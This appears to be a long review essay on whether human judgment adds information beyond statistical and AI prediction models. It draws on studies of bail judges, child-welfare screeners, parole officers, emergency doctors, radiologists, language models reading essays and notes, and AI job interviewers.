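Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher and about 30% if it was not. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and to 15% of the others.

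The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases the tool marked as needing investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still open the county's records, which contained the correct facts, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not look as carefully. The workers also heard the calls, so someone who heard a caller describe serious neglect could have ordered an investigation without noticing anything wrong with the score.

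In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had isolated valid broken-leg overrides, and the study of the software fault came close to doing so. The missing facts were real, and anyone with access to the database could check them. But the benchmark was the tool's own corrected score, so the study shows that people can compensate for a broken model but leaves open whether they can beat a working one. The figures on services also come from other workers' decisions about families who had already been investigated, so they only partly solve the selective labels problem.

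De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a similar case in Maryland, where clerical errors produced incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. People may therefore catch errors in one direction and miss them in the other, as the hotline workers did.

### When the override changes the outcome

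A bail judge's prediction is hard to separate from her decision, and the two are even harder to separate when the decision-maker's job is to help or supervise someone. In Georgia, an algorithm scores parolees from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialized supervision, but parole officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a boundary between levels.

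Parolees whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years. More lenient supervision made no significant difference, so officers who chose it may have saved effort with little harm.

The officers could have been right about who needed closer supervision, or such supervision might have reduced offending among almost anyone. The officers might also have picked people who were less likely to be arrested anyway. Assamidanov and Powell consider this last explanation unlikely, because officers tended to be stricter with people who had a history of violence. But those parolees were also slightly older and had fewer drug and property arrests, which usually predicts a lower risk of rearrest.

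The paper relies on parolees being assigned to officers at random, but its main analysis compares parolees whose officers overrode the algorithm with those whose officers followed it. Officers decided which parolees fell into each group, presumably for reasons that also affected the outcome, so random assignment doesn't ensure that the groups are comparable.

In a trial that began in 2016, Georgia State University assigned 520 new students to specially trained advisers, who had a risk-prediction tool and regularly reviewed each student's progress. Another 517 students got ordinary advice. After four years, the first group's average GPA was 0.16 points higher. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether the advisers' own knowledge of their students had contributed to this difference.

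The advisers learned things that weren't in the administrative data. One student couldn't walk long distances because of a medical condition, so an adviser found courses with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades that semester. During the study, five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and ticked off what they had done from a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling.

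Schechtman and colleagues say an action shows expertise if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and if that fact makes the action especially helpful. Recommending an easy course to everyone might raise grades but wouldn't show expertise.

They also prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can't establish all this. Suppose advisers send some students to the financial aid office, and 90% of those students return the next year, compared with 70% of students with identical records whom they don't send. The advisers may have found the students whom money would help, or the students who asked about money may have already decided to return, in which case the referral made no difference. The numbers would be the same either way. Effective help can also look harmful when it goes to students in crisis.

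The researchers could test whether an action was still related to later results after they accounted for the data available to an algorithm, and they found this for five kinds of action. On that basis, they estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were "plausibly" well targeted. The advisers' notes support this, with many references to money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

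The trial is good evidence that the whole programme worked at Georgia State, but it can't separate the effect of the advisers' judgment from that of the software, the extra attention or the regular reviews. None of the ten other institutions in the wider trial had significant benefits.

### Errors, impressions and feedback

The five settings differ in what people could see and in whether they learned how their decisions turned out:

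| Who overrode or used discretion | What they could see | Whether they saw the results | What they contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | A written report, and very little of the defendant | Rarely, since another judge usually handled a new arrest | Their own reading of extra facts | Worse than the algorithm for about 90% of judges |
| Hiring managers | Résumés and interviews | Rarely, since they didn't usually supervise the people they hired | A preference for a lower-scoring applicant | Workers left sooner |
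| Child-welfare screeners | The call and the correct records | Not reported | Often, a correction to a faulty score | Many mistakenly low scores did less harm |
| Parole officers | The parolee, over a long period | Yes, while supervision lasted | A different level of supervision | Fewer arrests after stricter supervision, for unclear reasons |
| College advisers | Repeated conversations with students | Yes, in grades each term | Help suited to the student | Probably useful, but unproven |

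The clearest success came from correcting a data error, which is a strong reason to let people see the underlying records and overrule a score that doesn't match them. But the county could have got the same benefit by fixing its software, so this success is only weak evidence that people notice things nobody could record.

The bail and hiring overrides relied more on impressions, and the people who made them rarely saw the results. Lack of feedback would help explain why experienced judges were no better than new ones. But five studies are too few to show that feedback explains the differences in accuracy, since the settings also differ in many other ways. The results for parole officers and advisers may look better partly because it is hard to tell whether they predicted people's outcomes or helped improve them.

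The differences between individual judges were at least as important as the average. A rule against overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but made the best judges' decisions worse. Letting only the best judges override would be ideal, but neither experience nor confidence is a good way to find them. A court would need to track each judge's results for years, and even then many estimates would be too imprecise to use fairly.

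### Reputation and blame

People can also override a model without thinking they know better. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how a worker could do this to look skilled. Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time, experts 90% and novices 60%. Their boss would want the experts to use their own judgment and the novices to copy the algorithm.

In the ideal arrangement, only experts would ever disagree with the algorithm. Disagreeing would then prove that someone was an expert, even if their forecast turned out to be wrong, so every novice would be tempted to do it. Weitzner shows that this arrangement can't last and that novices will override the algorithm at least some of the time. Weitzner's assumption that workers care only about how skilled they seem is too simple, but the result doesn't depend on workers misjudging their own ability.

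Judges also have to worry about blame, since releasing someone who then commits a terrible crime may put them in the news, while detaining a harmless person probably won't. Albright (2025) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an account of research on Kentucky's courts, reports that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same.

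The judges had therefore learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the consequences of mistakes for the judges, presumably because they could point to it if something went wrong. If so, some of their earlier strictness came from fear of blame, though an observer could easily have thought they had private information about who was dangerous.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

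## 2023–2026: Measuring what a person knows beyond the model

Records of overrides show whether people's decisions turned out well, but they are less useful for finding out what people knew. A bail judge who does worse than an algorithm may have no private information, or may have some and use it badly. Since 2023, researchers have developed ways to measure *residual information*, the information about an outcome that a person's judgment adds to the model's inputs. Others have worked out in theory how much it should help to be judged by someone who can listen.

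### A few chosen facts or many fixed ones

*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) compares two ways of evaluating a person. A model uses the same long list of facts for everyone. A human evaluator can take in fewer facts but learns them through conversation, so she may hear about one patient's sleep and another's finances. This could matter a great deal because one fact can change the meaning of another. Dizziness, for example, suggests something different in a patient who is fasting.

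In this setup, yes-or-no facts describe each person, and a rule turns those facts into an outcome, such as the severity of an illness. Both the human and the model have a few standard facts, such as test results. The model also has a large fixed share of the remaining facts, and the human has a smaller share. Each estimates the outcome as the average among all people who match on the facts available to that evaluator, so neither makes mistakes of interpretation. The conversation is also assumed to give the human whichever set of facts, among those she has room for, benefits the patient most.

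The *value of context* is the patient's payoff after this ideal conversation minus the payoff when the evaluator has only the standard facts. Suppose the patient's payoff is the evaluator's estimate of an outcome, which is +10 if two facts match and –10 if they don't. An evaluator who knows only the first fact estimates 0. If the patient's facts match, mentioning the second one raises the estimate to 10, so the value of context is 10. If the outcome depended only on the first fact, the value of context would be 0.

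Patients rarely know the rule, so Iakovlev and Liang average over all the rules a patient considers possible. They assume that the patient has no idea how the nonstandard facts affect the outcome, and that the outcome is equally unpredictable however many facts there are. They prove that, under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of facts grows.

Having more facts has two opposing effects. It gives the human more sets to choose from, so the best set should stand out more. But it also leaves more facts unknown after the conversation, so her estimate is an average over more possible people and hardly moves.

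The second force wins easily. As an illustration, suppose there are no standard facts, and for every combination of facts a separate coin toss has set the outcome at 0 or 1. The human can hear up to a tenth of the facts. The table shows the typical distance between her estimate and 0.5 when she hears as many facts as she can, and an upper limit on the expected value of context:

| Facts in total | Facts she can hear | Sets to choose from | Combinations she averages over | Typical distance from 0.5 | Limit on the value of context |
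|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 512 | 0.022 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 2 | 211 | 262,144 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 4 | 102,091 | 69 billion | 0.000002 | 0.00001 |

Iakovlev and Liang conclude that a patient who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the model once there are enough facts. If the human has 10% of the facts, the model has 90%, and the patient's payoff meets some mild conditions, 14 or more facts are enough. That low threshold is less surprising given that, with 14 facts, the human hears one and the model has 12.

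The assumption of complete ignorance is also very strong. In the coin-toss example, a model with 36 of the 40 facts still explains only a sixteenth of the variation in outcomes, because no fact is much use without all the others. This is seldom true of real predictions; school marks, for example, predict university grades fairly well on their own.

### When context keeps its value

The result can fail if people know in advance how a fact matters. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. Telling the doctor can change the estimate a lot, however many other facts there are.

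Their paper opens with the surgeon Atul Gawande's version of the broken-leg example. But a broken leg falls under this exception, as does the applicant's night job, because people already know which way such facts should change a prediction. The theorem is therefore a better argument against hoping that a conversation will reveal something useful than against Meehl's example.

Context can also be valuable when few facts matter. If only ten unrecorded facts affect how well someone will do a job, a candidate may be able to mention all ten in an interview. But if there are too many to discuss, the value of context shrinks as before.

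Iakovlev and Liang leave out information that the model cannot have, for example because of privacy rules. That is a large omission for studying the human uniqueness belief, since many people who hold it think the most important facts can't be recorded.

Some people should prefer the human evaluator even when every assumption holds. Suppose an employee's pay equals her evaluation. An evaluator who knows little about her will pay her about 60, and one who knows a lot will pay her either 20 or 100, with equal chances. The average is the same, but an employee who dislikes risk will prefer the 60. She should therefore choose the human because the human knows less about her, which doesn't support the belief that humans predict better.

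Choosing facts for each case can help a lot when the chooser knows which ones matter. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, simulated this with survey data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. An algorithm chose up to ten facts about each home to show to a simulated reader. Choosing them separately for each home cut the reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. The reader also did better with ten chosen facts than with all 43 characteristics other than price.

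This is good evidence that case-specific facts are valuable, but it doesn't favour human interviewers. Every fact was already in a database, and the algorithm could search the whole record for surprises, while an interviewer has to guess which question will reveal one.

### The paired-swap test

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a particular group of doctors knows more than a model. It looks at cases for which the model has identical inputs. Neither theory nor a simple comparison of accuracy can answer this question.

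Suppose two applicants have the same school marks and test scores, so the admissions formula predicts the same grade for both. An admissions officer predicts 3.5 for one and 2.9 for the other, and they later earn 3.4 and 3.0. Swapping his two forecasts would have made them much less accurate. He could have got one pair right by luck, but if swapping would make his forecasts worse in most pairs, he probably knows something about the applicants that the formula doesn't include.

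The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the person's total error across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two forecasts if the coin lands heads, and calculate the total error again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled versions that are at least as accurate as the real forecasts.

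If the person knows nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, chance determines which case in a pair got which forecast, and the real forecasts should do about as well as a typical shuffle. If very few shuffles are as accurate as the real forecasts, the person probably has residual information.

Here are five invented pairs of applicants:

| Pair | Officer's forecasts | Actual grades | Change in squared error if swapped |
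|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 and 2.9 | 3.4 and 3.0 | +0.48 |
| 2 | 3.2 and 3.0 | 3.3 and 2.8 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 2.8 and 3.1 | 2.5 and 3.1 | +0.36 |
| 4 | 3.6 and 3.3 | 3.4 and 3.5 | –0.06 |
| 5 | 2.7 and 3.0 | 2.6 and 3.0 | +0.24 |

Five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, so all of them can be checked without random shuffling. Two are at least as accurate as the officer's forecasts. One is the original set, and the other swaps only the fourth pair. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, which is suggestive but just misses the usual standard of 0.05. If he had also got the fourth pair the right way round, the p-value would have been 1/32, or about 0.03.

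With thousands of pairs, even a slight advantage would produce a small p-value, so a small p-value doesn't mean that the person knows a lot. A large p-value doesn't prove ignorance, especially when there are few pairs or the person gives nearly everyone the same forecast.

### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Hospitals can also use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to make this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has liver disease.

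The researchers treated a decision to admit as a forecast of a bad outcome. A bad outcome meant that the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

By that standard, the doctors were not very accurate. They admitted 86% of patients, but only about 42% of all patients had a bad outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. A cutoff of 7 would have been right 79% of the time but missed about a quarter of those patients.

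The doctors nevertheless passed the test. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In most pairs a swap made no difference, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. It mattered in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the right patient and sent the other one home. The p-value was below 0.001. With only 100 pairs, the doctors were right in five of the six that mattered, and the p-value was 0.061. (The researchers settled ties between real and shuffled versions by coin toss.)

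This is much more direct evidence of private information than most earlier comparisons between people and formulas could provide. No model that uses only those nine facts could have distinguished between the patients in a pair. The doctors had relevant information and used at least some of it well, even though a simple cutoff was more accurate overall.

Some of that information may have been as easy to record as the applicant's night job. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The nine facts don't include whether a patient takes them, but a doctor can find out by asking the patient.

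The 42 pairs may also make the doctors look better informed than they were. The test assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome. A similar patient at home whose bleeding stops by itself has no bad outcome on record. The researchers think the problem is limited, because a specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include readmissions.

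### Cases that no model in a class can tell apart

Exact matches become scarce as records become more detailed. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found that the nine facts divided 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Such small groups make it hard to tell which patients benefit from a doctor's opinion. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% standard would have led about 33 groups to pass by chance, even if the doctors knew nothing extra. The problem is worse with X-rays because no two images are the same.

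Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, solve this by grouping cases that are *algorithmically indistinguishable*. They first choose a class of models, such as all short decision trees. A group of cases qualifies if no model in the class can predict much about the differences in outcome within it. If *f*(*X*) is a model's prediction, *Y* is the outcome and α is a small number, then within the group:

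|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in the class

Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. After sorting all the cases into such groups, the researchers check whether the person's forecasts still covary with the outcome within them. If so, the person adds information that no model in the class provides.

Within each of the same groups, the researchers use a simple equation to predict the outcome from the person's forecast. They prove that the equation's mean squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between forecast and outcome, minus an allowance of 2α.

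Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, and a doctor says yes to half of the group and is right 70% of the time. If the models can't separate these patients at all, their best prediction is 50% for everyone, which has an error of 0.25. The equation predicts 70% for patients the doctor says yes to and 30% for the others, which reduces the error to 0.21. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, and four times its square is 0.04, which equals the improvement. If the doctor's answers were useless, the equation would give them no weight, so this method avoids the mistakes people make when they weigh their own information.

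In the emergency room, this approach replaced the 669 groups with seven. The doctors' decisions contained information about outcomes that no decision tree up to three levels deep could extract from the score and its nine inputs.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah also studied 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. Overall, the algorithms and the radiologists were about equally good at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. For 148 of the images (29.6%), all eight algorithms predicted a collapse. Because the algorithms' predictions were identical within this group, they could not correlate with the truth, but the radiologists' judgments did.

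The advantage looks smaller when counted in patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 didn't. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, giving 107 correct answers, compared with 106 for the algorithms. By the same calculation, the second radiologist was right 97 times and the third 107 times. Their answers contained real information, but simply following any one of them would have added at most one correct answer.

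The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, so they also had no private information. They must have read the images differently from these eight algorithms, and a better algorithm might learn to do the same. Passing this version of the test is therefore weaker evidence that people use context the model lacks than passing the original, in which the paired cases have identical records. The researchers also treated the majority view of five other radiologists as the truth, so habits shared by the profession would count as skill.

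A second experiment has a similar ambiguity. People looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The best set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm, but people's guesses still added information to the algorithm's predictions. The algorithm used only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, whereas participants saw the photograph itself. The information people added was therefore already in the photograph, which another model could analyse.

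### Getting a better prediction out of two

If a person has residual information, a combination of the person and the model can in principle beat both. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, express Meehl's broken leg as a formal condition. The person must sometimes detect a disease that the model misses, and sometimes recognise a false alarm. This is a very weak condition, because someone tossing a coin would meet it. The combination beats both only if the final decision also follows the correct one of the two often enough.

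An analysis of seven clinical case studies describes a "dominance trap", in which people could become less likely to correct an algorithm's mistakes when it was much more accurate than they were. They might then fail to use real knowledge of exceptions where the model is strongest.

Another difficulty is not knowing how good the second opinion is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person deciding whether to use an AI's forecast, but the same mathematics applies to a company deciding whether to add a person's forecasts to its model's. If the company knows exactly how the person's forecasts relate to the model's and to the outcome, any new information can help. But if it knows only that the person's forecasts are at least somewhat related to the outcome, it may mistake errors that the person and the model share for confirmation.

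Suppose 40% of the variance in the model's forecasts is error, and the covariance between the person's forecasts and the outcome is at least 0.5. Under Byun and Wilder's condition, giving the person some weight is guaranteed to reduce the company's squared error only if the covariance between the person's errors and the model's is always below 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The condition holds automatically if the errors tend to go in opposite directions. In forecasting and social science data, however, they found that the errors of people and language models tended to go in the same direction, which makes the condition harder to meet.

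### When extra knowledge changes nothing

A person's information can improve a forecast without changing the decision. Suppose a doctor should treat anyone with more than a 50% chance of having a disease, and the model puts a patient's chance at 20%. The doctor knows something that correctly raises this to 30%. The forecast is better, but the patient goes untreated either way. Similarly, the weaker of the two cues about Meehl's patient Jones improved the forecast but not the decision.

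Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that tests like the paired swap therefore measure the wrong thing for anyone deciding whether to pay for human review. They propose a measure called *boundary regret*, which is the loss from sticking with the model's choice after learning what the person knows:

boundary regret = value of the best action – value of the model's action

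Both values use the updated probability. The researchers prove that boundary regret, averaged over everything the person might report, equals the value of consulting the person. That value is zero if no possible report would change the best action.

Suppose a model gives many patients a 20% chance of disease, and a doctor can tell that half of them really have a 30% chance and the other half 10%. Using the doctor's estimates lowers the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.15. But if the treatment threshold is 50%, no patient's care changes.

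Now suppose that missing the disease is three times as bad as treating a healthy person, which puts the threshold at 25%. For a patient with a 30% chance of disease, the expected loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 without treatment and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with it. The boundary regret is 0.2 for these patients and zero for the rest, so consulting the doctor is worth 0.1 per patient on average, because the same knowledge as before now changes who is treated.

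In the real case of the 148 X-rays, about 72% of the patients had a collapsed lung. The share was 79% when the first radiologist said the lung had collapsed, and still 49% when the radiologist said it hadn't. If a missed collapse is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the best policy is to treat all 148 as positive, which is what the algorithms' answers imply.

Shah and colleagues tested their idea with five radiologists who each read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. They estimated how much each radiologist improved a model's forecasts and how much the radiologist's answers would improve decisions. They then varied the threshold for acting:

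| Threshold for acting | Average correlation between better forecasts and better decisions | Combinations with any estimated decision value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| 1/6 | –0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| 5/6 | –0.11 | 7 of 25 |

More informative radiologists also tended to be more useful when the threshold was one half. When it was five sixths, most radiologists had no decision value, because few of the model's probabilities were close enough to the threshold for a second opinion to move them across it. Even among the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most, an average of 97% had no decision value.

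This affects which cases a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can afford to review only some of them. In the researchers' simulation, with a threshold of one half and enough money to review 10% of cases, choosing cases by expected boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold raised it by 0.074, choosing those in which the radiologist was likely to improve the forecast most raised it by 0.046, and choosing at random raised it by 0.039. With the threshold at five sixths, no practical method raised the average reward by more than about 0.003.

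Boundary regret requires a fixed list of actions and agreement about how bad each mistake is. If the doctor could also order a cheap blood test for anyone above 25%, raising the probability from 20% to 30% would matter. People may also disagree about how to weigh the mistakes, as they often do in admissions or bail decisions. The paired-swap test doesn't depend on those choices in the same way, so it is still useful for testing whether people know anything the model doesn't before anyone has decided how to use that knowledge.

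## 2024–2026: When machines can read notes and conduct interviews

The emergency doctors who passed the paired-swap test knew things about their patients that nine recorded facts left out. The doctors' notes might have contained some of that information, but for most of the history of these comparisons, formulas needed numbers or ticked boxes. Most of what people learn about a case is recorded in sentences, if anyone writes it down at all. Language models can now read those sentences, and some can hold the conversations that produce them, so researchers can start to test how much context is impossible to record.

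### What encoding loses

In 1996, Grove and Meehl wrote that "anything capable of being recorded in a document can be encoded". A researcher could count how often a social worker's notes use the words a thesaurus lists under "aggressive". A nurse's remark that a patient is "withdrawn" could enter a formula as a 1 or a 0. Grove and Meehl accepted that encoding loses some of the flavour of a personality described in prose, but they doubted that the lost part improves prediction, because clinicians who had the prose predicted no better than formulas without it.

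That last step is weaker than the rest. The clinicians may have lost because they used the prose badly, and a better reader might have learned more from it.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes the opposing case in *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024). He argues that to combine information from many people, an institution needs everyone to record it in the same way, in a form strangers can understand, which means leaving out whatever makes sense only in its original context. Nguyen gives every student essay both written comments and a letter grade. The comments can refer to what the student was attempting and to their earlier conversations. A university can average the grade with thousands of others only because it leaves out this context.

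Categories lose detail too. The International Classification of Diseases has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed and a commode. It has two entries for falls in the natural world, one for cliffs and one for everything else, including trees and haystacks.

Suppose a university wants to predict which students will drop out. Grove and Meehl's view implies that it should add tutors' comments to its model and test whether the forecasts improve. But the comments may lose meaning outside their original context, on Nguyen's view. "Much better than last time" is useful to someone who remembers last time, but not very useful to a stranger or a model that has only this one comment.

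Nguyen also complains that institutions collect free-text notes and then ignore them because they can't add them up. Language models largely solve that problem. A hospital could now tell the haystacks from the trees if somebody had typed the word, but the models can't supply what the writer of a note took for granted and left out.

Nguyen's essay is mostly about goals, not accuracy. A university can easily train a model to predict who will graduate, but no large dataset records which students became wiser or more curious, so the university may end up pursuing graduation rates instead. That is a good reason to choose carefully what a model predicts, but it isn't evidence that a tutor would predict graduation better.

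Nguyen comes close to the human uniqueness belief in one remark, where he suggests that some people may be good at judging the maturity of those they know well, even though no institution could use such judgments on a large scale. That is plausible, but researchers have to test it like any other claim about accuracy. The Illinois inmates who gave hunches about fellow prisoners in 1934 knew them well but did slightly worse than Burgess's tally.

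An institution can sometimes train a model to imitate the people who read its applications. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a project in which admissions officers scored application essays for seven personal qualities, including intrinsic motivation and a willingness to help others. The researchers used the scores to train language models to find the same qualities in other essays. Recording these impressions as data also makes it possible to check whether they help to predict grades.

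### Predictions from children's essays

In 1969, more than 10,000 British 11-year-olds wrote essays, averaging about 250 words, imagining their lives at 25. They belonged to a study that has followed people born in one week of 1958 ever since. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, Wolfram (2025) used the essays to predict the children's cognitive ability at 11 and the education they had completed by 33.

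A language model converted each essay into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, known as an *embedding*. Wolfram added several hundred measures of things like vocabulary and spelling mistakes, then combined several statistical methods to make the predictions. The embedding supplied nearly all the accuracy. For comparison, he made predictions from the children's DNA and from their teachers' ratings. The figures show the share of variation that each source accounted for among people whose results he had not used to fit the model:

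| Source | Cognitive ability at 11 | Education by 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's ratings | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Essay | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Genetic data | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.38 |

A page of a child's writing was therefore almost as informative as the ratings of a teacher who knew the child. Wolfram's figures imply that the essay and the ratings together accounted for about 31% of the variation in education, compared with 26% for the essay alone. The teachers' advantage was greater for disruptive and aggressive behaviour at 16, where their ratings accounted for 19% of the variation and the essays for 8%, presumably because children don't write much about their bad behaviour in an essay about being 25.

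This supports the claim that people who know a child notice useful things, but counts against the claim that nobody can record them. The teachers rated things like number work and oral ability on five-point scales and underlined descriptions of behaviour that fitted the child. A statistical model then made the forecasts.

The same essays were much less useful for predicting mental health. In *No Transformer Beats Six Covariates*, Kua, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 7,226 people would report many symptoms of depression at age 23; 6.9% did. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who reported many symptoms than to one who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

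A simple equation scored 0.737 using six facts: the child's sex, tested ability, father's social class, the parents' psychiatric history, and two teacher ratings of behaviour. The best model that used only the essays scored 0.670. Four chat models, which rated each essay for qualities like optimism and sense of purpose, scored between 0.54 and 0.57. Adding the models' scores to the equation one at a time did not detectably improve it.

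Kua and colleagues then split each trained model's score into the part that the six facts could explain and the remainder. The first part alone scored about 0.72, better than the whole, while the remainder scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The models had mostly inferred information from the writing that was already on file, such as the child's sex and test performance. The same problem arises with the admissions officer who notices that an applicant thinks carefully, when her marks already reflect it.

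The language models were small or old by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one might detect more. Kua and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which people coded the essays by hand for signs of well-being. Those codes were related to later symptoms even after adjusting for the childhood facts, so human readers may have noticed something the models did not detect. But such a relationship can be too weak to improve predictions noticeably. In another group of children, recordings of speech at about age 11 did help predict emotional problems up to six years later, beyond the risk factors people had rated.

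### Searching notes for what a model missed

Text is most useful when it contains information that the existing prediction lacks. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) train a language model to look for such information.

Suppose an AI reads X-rays and gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of heart trouble, and it is right on average. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat none of them, which is the correct decision for 60 of them. The radiologist's reports on 30 of the patients mention an enlarged heart, and 20 of those 30 have heart trouble. Treating only those 30 raises the number of correct decisions to 70, so the doctor needs to know about this finding.

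The reports on 50 of the patients mention fluid around the lungs, and 20 of those 50 have heart trouble, which is 40%, the same as before. Fluid may be a strong warning sign among patients in general, but the AI has already accounted for it, and mentioning it again would only tempt the doctor to count it twice.

The method finds such signals in four steps:

1. A language model reads a large set of past reports and lists the findings they mention, leaving out those that are too rare to study.
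2. It goes back through the reports and marks which findings appear in each.
3. A regression estimates the probability of the outcome from the AI's prediction and the findings.
4. For each past case, the researchers select the smallest set of findings that would have improved the decision the most. They train the language model to pick out those findings, then reward it for useful ones and give it nothing for any that the report doesn't contain.

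To test this, Guo and colleagues built an artificial version of the heart problem in which the first prediction ignored two findings. The trained model matched the missing findings to the right patients better than the same model did without training, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both omissions and false alarms. It also found useful signals in real data from radiology reports, chatbot conversations and reviews of scientific papers.

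In the test with human participants, 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large panel. Participants could see each conversation and the verdict of one group from the panel. They were right 49.8% of the time with no other help and 60.9% of the time with the extra signals. With another model's direct predictions, which contained more information about the right answer, they were right 48.2% of the time.

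The signals came from conversations the participants were already reading, so they added no new facts. The participants had overlooked or misjudged information they already had. A language model evidently did the same, to a lesser degree, when judging whether scientific papers had been accepted. It was right 76.6% of the time with the paper and its reviews, and 78.9% when it also received signals drawn from those reviews.

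The method discards rare findings because it needs enough past cases to learn how much a finding matters. It would probably leave out a professor's hip cast. When Guo and colleagues showed their results to two physicians, one noticed that the program had missed a patient's history of heart problems. A general language model might recognise the importance of a hip cast, much as people do, because it was trained on a great deal of text about broken legs. But nobody could check its judgment of that cue against a table, so it would need the sort of track record that Meehl wanted from clinicians.

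### Job interviews by a machine

All these methods rely on what somebody has written down. In 1996 Grove and Meehl mentioned the "science fiction" idea of a computer that would analyse a patient's words during therapy and send signals to the therapist, and they thought it would be foolish to dismiss it. Machines can now go further and ask the questions themselves.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) tested this with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with a voice AI and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The AI and the recruiters followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. All applicants also took a language and reasoning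 test. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

In a survey, 61% of the company's recruiters predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse. Nearly half (48%) predicted that the people it interviewed would be less likely to stay in the job, while only 13% predicted they would be more likely to stay.

Of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human, a relative increase of 12%. The share who started work was 18% higher in the AI group, and the share who stayed for at least a month was 17% higher. The additional offers explain only part of the increase in starts, since these figures also imply about 5% more starts per offer. Among applicants who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still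 be there after a month.

In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that hired workers' productivity did not fall. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that the productivity records don't cover everyone hired, and that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the company after the experiment ended, though the company had no part in the analysis.

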